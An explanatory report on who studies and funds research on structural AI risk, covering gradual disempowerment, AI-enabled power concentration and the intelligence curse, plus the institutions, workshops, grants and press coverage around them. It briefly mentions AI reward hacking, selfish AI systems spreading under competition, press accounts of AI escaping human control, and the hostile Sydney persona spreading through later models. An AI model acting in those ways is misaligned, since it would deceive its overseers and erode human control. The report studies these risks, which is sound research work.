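# Who studies and who funds research on structural AI risk

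## What structural AI risk is, and who counts as working on it

Structural AI risk is harm that artificial intelligence could cause by changing incentives, institutions and the balance of power, even when every system works as intended and nobody uses one maliciously. For example, a firm might legally replace its staff with capable AI because its rivals have done so. If most firms do the same, wages may fall, and workers may lose the political influence they had when their labor was needed. No single firm could have prevented this by behaving better. Philosophers, economists, political scientists and machine-learning researchers study such harms in universities, small nonprofits and AI companies, often under different names.

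### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article for the law and security site Lawfare, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe complained that analysts sorted AI harms into only two kinds, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that someone causes by using AI unethically, such as a fraudster who automates phishing emails. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the environment and incentives in which people act. Privacy is one example. Once AI makes personal data easy to collect and profitable to sell, a shop that would rather not track its customers has a reason to do so, because its competitors do.

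Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent (and still disputed) account of the war's origins, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive fears into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the categories by asking what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Stopping the fraudster or making the car's engineer more careful would make the harm much less likely, but replacing one general in 1914 would have left the timetables in place.

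Institutions also influence machines. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision software. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

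Whether that crash counts as structural depends on the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. By that test the Uber crash is an ordinary accident, because it probably would not have happened if one engineer had left the brake on. By the looser standard of 2019 it is partly structural, because the pressure to cut corners would have remained whatever that engineer did. The looser standard seems more useful for finding out who studies the subject, because much of the relevant research is about such pressures.

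"Systemic risk" is a near-synonym, but its meaning varies. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses it for labour-market disruption and risks to human autonomy, and treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories, according to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary from IISD, a Canadian sustainability institute. The EU uses the term more narrowly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company team that assesses "systemic risk" to comply with the code may therefore never look at jobs or at who holds power.

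### Four versions of the danger

Researchers who accept the general idea disagree about what AI would change and who would gain the power that people lose. Most of the work follows one of four accounts.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems have served people fairly well because they needed people to run them. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not, and humanity cedes control to institutions that no one really directs.

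In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative risk" for many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and job loss, that reinforce one another and weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This build-up can leave people without working institutions even if nobody else gains control of them.

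AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes the danger to automation, which could lower the value of most people's labour and let a few company heads or officials use AI to do what once took a large workforce. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals.

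The intelligence curse is the idea that states and companies that earn money from AI lose their reason to invest in people. On this view, ordinary people lose their bargaining power with the governments and firms that used to need their work and taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this with states that live off oil or minerals and neglect their citizens, though they discuss Norway as an exception.

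Power concentration doesn't fit neatly in this group, because a coup has culprits and looks a lot like misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, commented on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that to him "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The argument for including power concentration is that automation would create the opportunity, whoever took it. The accounts also overlap. Kulveit and colleagues, 80,000 Hours, and Drago and Laine all describe governments that stop representing their citizens once AI profits replace taxes on wages, so an organisation that studies this mechanism could fairly appear under any of the three.

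Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the slow versions of the risk. He complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group trace only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the protest and conflict that might stop it. This is a little unfair to Kulveit's group, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that economic pressure would spill over into politics and culture and weaken any resistance. The objection still implies that scholars of social movements should count as working on the subject, though few of them appear in its reading lists so far.

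### The two older communities

Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the wider field of AI safety to philosophical writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned these concerns into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking (a system earns its score without doing the job) and scalable oversight (people must supervise work that they cannot fully check). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) observe in *Misalignment or misuse?* that leading companies and academic safety researchers both treat alignment as a main route to safe AI, but they add that an aligned system still does what some person wants, and that person may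 want something catastrophic. Shah and colleagues cover misalignment and misuse but put structural risks out of scope, because each such risk often needs its own remedy and many call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create.

AI ethics is the study of how AI systems, especially those already in use, affect people and who bears the harm. Its researchers look for bias in data and models, ask who should be held responsible for wrong decisions, and press companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected. They draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system causes harm, alignment researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for existing inequalities that the system has picked up and now spreads. Much of the work is sociotechnical, meaning it examines the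 software together with the institutions, workers and communities around it.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined people from the same camp. Critics on the ethics side say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Critics on the safety side reply that calls for justice are seldom specific enough for an engineer to know what to change. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his concerns "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Kasirzadeh cites the remark as an example of the split and tries to bridge it with her own theory, which starts from the social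 harms that ethics researchers had catalogued and ends at the catastrophe that safety researchers fear. Most structural work falls between the two camps, sharing the ethics side's interest in institutions and the safety side's willingness to think about very bad outcomes that have not happened yet.

### Who counts

Work is dedicated if its stated subject is a structural AI risk, even if it never uses that phrase. Examples include a research programme on gradual disempowerment and a job whose description mentions AI-driven concentration of power. Work is related if it bears on such a risk under another name, such as automation and wages or competition law. A foundation is counted by the money it gives, with funding for dedicated and related work listed separately, and making grants does not qualify its staff as researchers. 80,000 Hours similarly writes that many people work on power concentration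 in general, but very few work on the kind that AI drives, and fewer still do so full time.

Lists of "key organisations" tend to mix groups that do the research with groups that fund it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a companion guide, lists four places where someone might do relevant research, and one of them is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. A footnote discloses that Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

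Whether the labour economist Anton Korinek counts as working on structural AI risk depends on the rule. In 2018 he and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about AI and the workers it displaces. He and Donghyun Suh later modelled what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. Drago and Laine cite the model for the claim that wages plummet by default. But they also note a scenario in which the share of tasks that only people can do drops and then levels off, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

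Neither paper is dedicated work, because the stated subject is pay and employment, not the loss of human influence. Both are important related work, and the full version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the 2018 paper as an earlier study of one societal system in isolation. If a foundation paid Korinek for another wage model under a programme on AI and political power, the grant would count as money for structural risk even if the equations stayed the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name labour displacement among their own examples of structural harm, so someone who took them literally could object that Korinek has been doing dedicated work for years. There is no fully satisfying answer to this objection. The stated subject is a crude criterion, but outsiders can check it without guessing at anyone's motives.

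### What public sources show and miss

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect, but they miss more than one might expect. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. They also couldn't include the 2025 proceedings of two large machine-learning conferences, which were not yet available. These choices were sensible for their purpose, but none of the main texts on structural risk described above would have appeared in their data. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for Lawfare, Drago and Laine put their essays on their own website, and 80,000 Hours publishes its guides online. Kasirzadeh's article appeared in a philosophy journal. Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper at ICML 2025, one of the two conferences missing from the count.

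Staff pages don't show how much time people spend on the subject, so someone who works on it one day a week is listed the same way as a full-time colleague. Anyone adding up staff lists could also have counted Zwetsloot three times in 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Yale, a research fellow at Georgetown and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Comparing sizes fairly requires full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person working full time for a year), which outsiders usually have to estimate.

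Funding records are less complete. Some funders keep public databases with the amount, recipient and date of each grant, but private donors don't have to announce their gifts, and records of grants for an organisation's general costs don't show which projects the money paid for. American charities file annual accounts with the tax authorities, so their total spending becomes public, often a year or more later. Universities and companies include spending on small research teams in much larger budgets.

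Research that AI companies never publish is the hardest gap to judge. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper but add that much of their technical work will be relevant to those risks anyway, so the exclusion is weak evidence about what the rest of Google DeepMind does. Duplicate names make a headcount too high and unpublished work makes it too low, but these errors don't cancel out neatly. Funding totals are mostly minimums, except where one funder passes a grant through another and both list it, so the money is counted twice.

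## How the community formed, from 2019 to 2026

### The Oxford institute and its governance group

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their 2019 article, both had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. FHI first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine *Asterisk*. AI became a central subject after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival and found that the chapter on AI needed its own book.

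Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in the *FHI Final Report* that staff at the Future of Humanity Institute came to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to build and use AI safely was a separate set of problems. Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program and published a research agenda in 2018. The programme eventually became the institute's largest team.

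FHI had already worked on related questions. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between AI projects and found that winner-takes-all competition can reward haste over caution. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers that all rely on the same catastrophe models might create a systemic risk. Sandberg writes that the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford centre. A sister programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-cited estimate that automation might put 47 percent of jobs at risk, and that research also moved to a different Oxford programme. By the time Dafoe's group formed, most of the work closest to economics had left FHI.

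FHI was well funded. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The larger grant was then the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the institute. FHI used the money to train people as well as hire them. Its Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018 under Owen Cotton-Barratt, let young researchers spend two years there, partly because the institute had found most job applicants too narrow. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and had put desks wherever they would fit.

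In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames bureaucracy for the closure. One administrator invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. This is an insider's account, and Oxford has offered little to counter it. In its public statement, which the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces from a philosophy blog, the university thanks the researchers and calls the decision difficult but gives no reason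 for it.

Because of the freeze, many researchers had left long before the closure. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's farewell page, AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue its topics. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, and FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* still listed him there in March 2026. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

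Jan Kulveit, a physicist from Prague, was a research fellow at FHI before he co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), according to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme. During the pandemic he co-founded a forecasting project that advised several governments. At ACS he studies systems made up of people and AIs, which is close to what he later wrote about in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

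### Writers outside Oxford

Most of the early writing on slow failure came from North America. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted *What failure looks like*, an essay about people gradually losing influence over a world that AI systems increasingly run. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, published a long research agenda on AI and human survival in 2020. In 2023 Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. The same year Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would tend to spread selfish AI systems.

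These writers shared no institute or programme and were connected mostly by co-authorship. Critch wrote first with Krueger and then with Russell. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which cites Critch and Russell in its opening sentence on existential risk. An 80,000 Hours guide of the same name recommends work by Christiano, Critch and Russell, and Hendrycks alongside that of Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh. Listing them together makes the early texts look more like one tradition than they probably did at the time. Hendrycks, for instance, was writing about evolution, and other people later made the links to states and wages.

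### The paper and its workshops

In January 2025 Kulveit and Raymond Douglas posted *Gradual Disempowerment* with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, Krueger and David Duvenaud. Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Duvenaud is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto. The paper gave the slow version of the danger a name that journalists and funders could use. After peer review, ICML accepted a version for its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Until then, researchers in the field had mostly seen the argument in blog posts and preprints.

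On 14 July 2025, four of the paper's six authors, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria alongside the ICML 2025 conference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and the "equilibria" are the stable arrangements that a society might settle into afterwards. An attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), list the four as the organisers. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the workshop.

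The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen talks by people from machine learning, political science, law and several small nonprofits. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, opened by asking whether people with decent values could compete with those who want only to copy themselves and use up resources. Other speakers covered wealth concentration, AI-enabled authoritarianism, and how AI output and human culture can reinforce each other until one set of beliefs takes over.

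The sharpest exchange was between two branches of the old Oxford group. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI replied with a game-theoretic model in which competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare if there are only two of them. Patell's result is narrow because it depends on the number of states, but it gave the pessimists a specific claim to answer.

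In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud writes that nobody has yet described an especially plausible future in which human interests survive AGI, and that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also feared that a well-run workshop would suggest that experts had the problem under control. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

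Duvenaud and Kulveit organised a follow-up with Stephen Casper, who had spoken in Vancouver, and Maria Kostylew. It took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025 and overlapped with the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* was broader than Vancouver's. It included Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on automation, Sandberg on "Cyborg Leviathans", and Turan on ["Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control"](the same announcement).

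The line-up that the Schwartz Reisman Institute published in advance also included Kasirzadeh and several Google DeepMind staff. People who had written about accumulating harms, wages and company research were now due to speak at the same event. The gathering was still modest by the standards of AI safety. Neither Duvenaud's summary nor the institute's account gives an attendance figure for Vancouver, but FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended an alignment meeting just before the same NeurIPS.

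The organisers planned the May 2026 workshop as a separate event that did not rely on a larger conference, to be held on 23 and 24 May at Lighthaven in Berkeley. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists early writers among the speakers. Christiano, whose 2019 essay was about failure, was to give a talk called "A typical, reasonably-good future". Critch was to speak on shared ideas of goodness, and Krueger on how to pause AGI. With Krueger on the programme, all six people who wrote the January 2025 paper had either organised one of these workshops or been listed as a speaker. This suggests that they were committed, but also that the community was small.

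Other events soon used similar titles for different purposes. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026 during the machine-learning conference ICLR, covered what research would still be relevant after AGI. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a satellite event of ICML 2026 in Seoul, started from the optimistic forecasts of AI company leaders and focused on how to spread the benefits. Both are relevant to structural risk, but neither was dedicated to it, so counting every "post-AGI" event would overstate how fast the community has grown.

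### Training and recruitment

FHI's two-year scholarships have no obvious successor. One current route is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with established mentors for a few months, mostly on alignment. Kulveit is one of its mentors. A scholar working with him might study gradual disempowerment or, just as easily, his mathematical theories of cooperation, so we can't infer much from his role about how many people MATS trains in this subject.

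80,000 Hours reaches people earlier, when they are still choosing a career. It had its own links to the Oxford circle, and until early 2023 it described itself on its website as affiliated with FHI. 80,000 Hours published its guide to gradual disempowerment in April 2025, three months after the paper appeared, and expanded its guide to extreme power concentration that December.

80,000 Hours places extreme power concentration in its highest-priority category and calls it one of the most pressing problems in the world, though its top-rated problem is still a takeover by power-seeking AI. It describes gradual disempowerment more cautiously, as potentially very important but very uncertain, and says more people should work on clarifying it. It labels its guides to both problems "exploratory", a sign that its research on them is at an early stage.

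Although 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration highly, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind while doing something else, because a badly executed plan could backfire. It thinks people who are well placed to help should probably do so. Its guide to gradual disempowerment mainly recommends research, and suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning. Alignment groups rarely recruit from most of those disciplines, so the guide could widen the community if graduates act on it. The guide lists only four organisations, which suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of jobs.

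Its guide to gradual disempowerment also points readers to five of its own podcast interviews, including one with Duvenaud and one with Shulman, who co-authored FHI's model of AI races. Someone could therefore hear about the problem, learn the arguments about it and look for work through one organisation.

80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Coefficient Giving was also FHI's most important funder, under its former name, and it employed the first keynote speaker in Vancouver. This doesn't show that the grantmaker influenced the rankings. But the charity, the workshops and FHI's alumni share colleagues and funding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

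### The general press

Newspapers first covered the idea as a side argument in stories about rogue AI. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained how AI might escape human control. It also quoted Krueger, by then chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that works on societal-scale risks from AI. He described a slower process in which people delegate decisions to AI, even about whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

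A month later, CBS News devoted an article to the slow version, gradual disempowerment. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, last updated on 20 October 2026, uses the example of an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., which must replace its staff with robots once a competitor does. Kulveit explains to the reporter the paper's argument about states that no longer need their citizens.

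The article is fair evidence that the idea has spread beyond specialists, though weaker than it seems. Its reporter, Shaun Raviv, holds a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds news coverage of AI, so the story does not show that CBS would have paid for the reporting itself. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, says in the article that the scenario is "not in the mainstream consciousness".

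Raviv also interviewed Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher from outside the network who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mitchell told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and then cannot step in when the system fails. She proposes adding deliberate friction, meaning set points at which a person has to stop and check the machine's work, and credits the idea to the "ethical AI community".

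## Researchers who expect a gradual loss of human control

Researchers who expect a gradual loss of human control argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. If AI ended that need, they argue, people might lose much of the benefit, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### The argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his five co-authors apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly without trying, because the system needs their work. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it by earning a living too. None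 of those workers has to care about the customer. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. Most people would then no longer get their money from wages, and households would lose their influence as customers too. Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to read X-rays within ten years, they may decide not to train as radiologists, and the resulting shortage would give hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

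Competition makes it hard to hold back from handing decisions to AI. A firm that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and it pays payroll taxes and follows workplace rules that have few equivalents for software. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Each step can therefore be a sensible choice for whoever takes it.

Public revenue is the clearest example of what might follow. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of Charles Tilly, think this dependence explains much of why states built schools and extended political rights. If most of the money came instead from taxes on AI profits, a long teachers' strike or a wave of emigration would cost the treasury little, and the government would lose less by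 ignoring the people involved. Elections might continue, but one of the pressures that make governments respect them would be gone. Automated police and armies would weaken another check, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on people they live among.

The historical evidence for this step is suggestive but not strong. The main precedent is oil states that need little from their citizens. Many of them were autocracies before they found oil, so it is hard to tell how much the oil money changed. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Today's rich democracies resemble Norway more than the Gulf monarchies, which is some reason for hope. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, and the scenario removes that need too.

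Culture would change in a less familiar way. Ideas and habits have always needed people to carry them, and a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. The limit no longer holds once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then produce a similar character after a few lines of prompting. People's fascination with Sydney clearly helped it spread, so the example shows a mixture of human and machine selection. A reader who posted *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* particularly praised the point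 about culture losing this limit.

The last step in the argument is that the obvious fixes rely more heavily on systems that are themselves under pressure. A government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on money the government could withhold, while the government would need very little from them. This is a good reason not to treat a universal basic income as a complete answer, although people with no wages would still be better off with one. If the state regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they can say and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was manipulating them.

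How bad the result would be depends on whether people's disempowerment is relative or absolute. In the relative case, people could grow richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose workers now receive 60 of every 100 units of output. If the economy grew thirtyfold while their income only tripled, they would receive 180 of 3,000 units. Their share would fall from 60 percent to 6, and most economic decisions would follow someone else's preferences. In the absolute case, people could no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

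Duvenaud defended the step from relative to absolute disempowerment in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He expects the early years to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and much better services, and the danger to come after the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. Using an acre to feed one family might then seem "criminally decadent" when the same energy could run millions of virtual minds. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent, but says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. His estimate covers more than this step, but that is still a large gap in the case for such a high number. The argument that people would lose influence seems considerably stronger than the argument that they would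 lose their lives, and one can accept the first without the second.

Sociologists also question whether people would tolerate the earlier steps in a gradual loss of control, a doubt that Jedlička presses. Others argue that well-aligned AI would help people prevent the whole process.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, heavier taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that could bargain on a person's behalf at machine speed, but they don't claim to have a solution. They expect limits to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that passed such rules alone might also end up weaker than countries that had already sidelined their citizens.

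### The authors and their bases

Two of the six now work mainly at ACS, the Prague group that Kulveit co-founded. Douglas gave his affiliation as Telic Research when the paper appeared. By August 2026, his MATS profile listed him as a senior researcher at ACS Research, the group's current name. He published epidemiology research during the pandemic and advised the British government.

ACS has its academic home at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study. In April 2026 the center's staff list still included Kulveit and described him as a theorist of complex systems and AI alignment. The center's page *Natural and artificial intelligence* names him as coordinator and lists five contributors: Tomáš Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Marek Hudík and Ammann. Douglas isn't on it, so the page doesn't match the group's actual staff. Kulveit, the five contributors and Douglas make seven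 people, which is probably more than the number of full-time staff, since Ammann's main job was elsewhere when the paper came out.

The group was trying to grow in late 2025, when *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area at $80,000 to $300,000. If all seven people worked full time at those rates, salaries alone would total roughly $560,000 to $2.1 million a year, though this is a guess and could be well off.

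One of the three advertised jobs was a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, who could do economic modelling, theory or history. The other two were on what ACS Research calls LLM psychology, the study of how language models behave and describe themselves, including how ideologies spread between AIs. ACS told applicants to expect a small team of polymaths, a lot of travel and, on some topics, weak feedback on whether their work was good. It also said the psychology work was closely coordinated and the disempowerment work less so. ACS comes closest to being an institution for this subject, but only part of its work is dedicated to it.

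ACS has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. The fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators across three tracks advised on where his money should go, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Kasirzadeh, who had written about one version of structural risk, was an evaluator on the fairness track. She therefore helped to advise a donor whose fund had supported researchers studying another version.

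Duvenaud, a computer science professor at Toronto, used to lead the alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team tests whether models behave as intended. His background gives some weight to his view that passing such tests isn't enough, but it doesn't settle the matter, because his claims about states and property rights belong to history and economics, where he has no special standing.

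In January 2025 Krueger was at the University of Montreal and Mila, the city's AI research institute. He has since become chief executive of Evitable and moved further towards public advocacy than his co-authors. His interest in pausing AGI fits with the paper, because if nobody has a workable plan for keeping people in charge, delaying the technology gives more time to find one.

When the paper came out, Ammann worked mainly at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, and had a second affiliation with ACS. Turan worked mainly at Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit.

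### Turning the argument into projects

In May 2025 Douglas posted *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of projects he would have liked to do himself or see someone else do well. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in ten to twenty hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

Douglas said the project he most wanted to do was finding indicators of disempowerment, though he was making no effort to do it. The paper had suggested several. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They could also track how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular entertainment people still create. A political indicator is the complexity of new laws, on the assumption that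 citizens lose influence over rules they can't understand.

That last indicator shows how hard the project is. Tax law was complicated long before AI, so a rising score might not mean much. A government could also improve its score by passing short, readable laws and leaving the details to software, which would make things worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it, which Douglas lists among the problems to solve. He also warns that the governments that would have to act on the numbers might want their citizens to have less influence. He considers red tape against disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, so even a crude indicator could help regulators decide where to add red tape.

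Another project is to study historical cases in which one group lost power without an obvious defeat. Douglas's examples include Japan's Meiji Restoration, the East India Company's rule in India, Norway's handling of its oil and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. For each, he wants to know how influence moved between the economy, the state and the culture.

Supporters of the theory discuss the aristocracy more than any other case. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see the factories going up, and many knew the factory owners, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud, who used the example in his interview, takes it as a warning to anyone who plans to live off shares in AI companies, because owning the main assets of the old economy didn't secure a place in the new one. But he also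 thinks the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which fits relative disempowerment and gives little support to the absolute kind. Another weakness of the comparison is that the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human and wanted many of the same things.

Douglas would also like to see simulated societies. Researchers can already run experiments in which hundreds of AI agents interact. They could give a group a slogan or a superstition and watch whether it spreads, then change how the agents choose whom to copy and run the experiment again. They could also test whether a group stuck in an arrangement that hurts all its members can find a way out. Such experiments would test the claim about culture more directly than anything in the original paper. Simulations of present-day models may not tell us much about the more capable ones that the theory is about,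 though Douglas thinks that working out which experiments would be useful is a worthwhile project.

He also asked for the best versions of the arguments against him. One is that people can keep pace with AI by owning a slice of everything, as index-fund investors do with the stock market. Another is that prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks, as in the arithmetic above, where workers end up three times as rich. Both arguments assume that people will keep what they own, and Douglas complains that existing economic models mostly take property rights for granted. He suggests asking when such rights have collapsed and why they usually hold.

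Douglas thinks readers who took the paper to be mainly about competition missed several dynamics, including institutions that seek influence without any rival to beat, and technologies, such as certain drugs, that make people harm themselves though nobody gains an edge from it. If competition were the whole problem, a strong enough world government could solve it, but Douglas treats whether one could solve the actual problem as an open question.

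### Measuring the loss

One project discussed in Duvenaud's interview is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, meant to track how much agency people are losing over time. A related idea is to train language models only on text from before some date, such as 1950, and check how well they predict what came next. If they did well, researchers could use similar methods to forecast the effects of present-day policies. Duvenaud said this work was in its "beta" stage.

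Other researchers have tried to define the loss more exactly. *AI for Human Agency*, a small project, distinguishes three losses that an overall score might combine. People may lose their understanding of how decisions around them are made, their ability to decide without AI help, or their influence over what happens. A doctor who always accepts the software's diagnosis has lost the ability to decide without AI help but perhaps not her influence, since her signature still determines the treatment.

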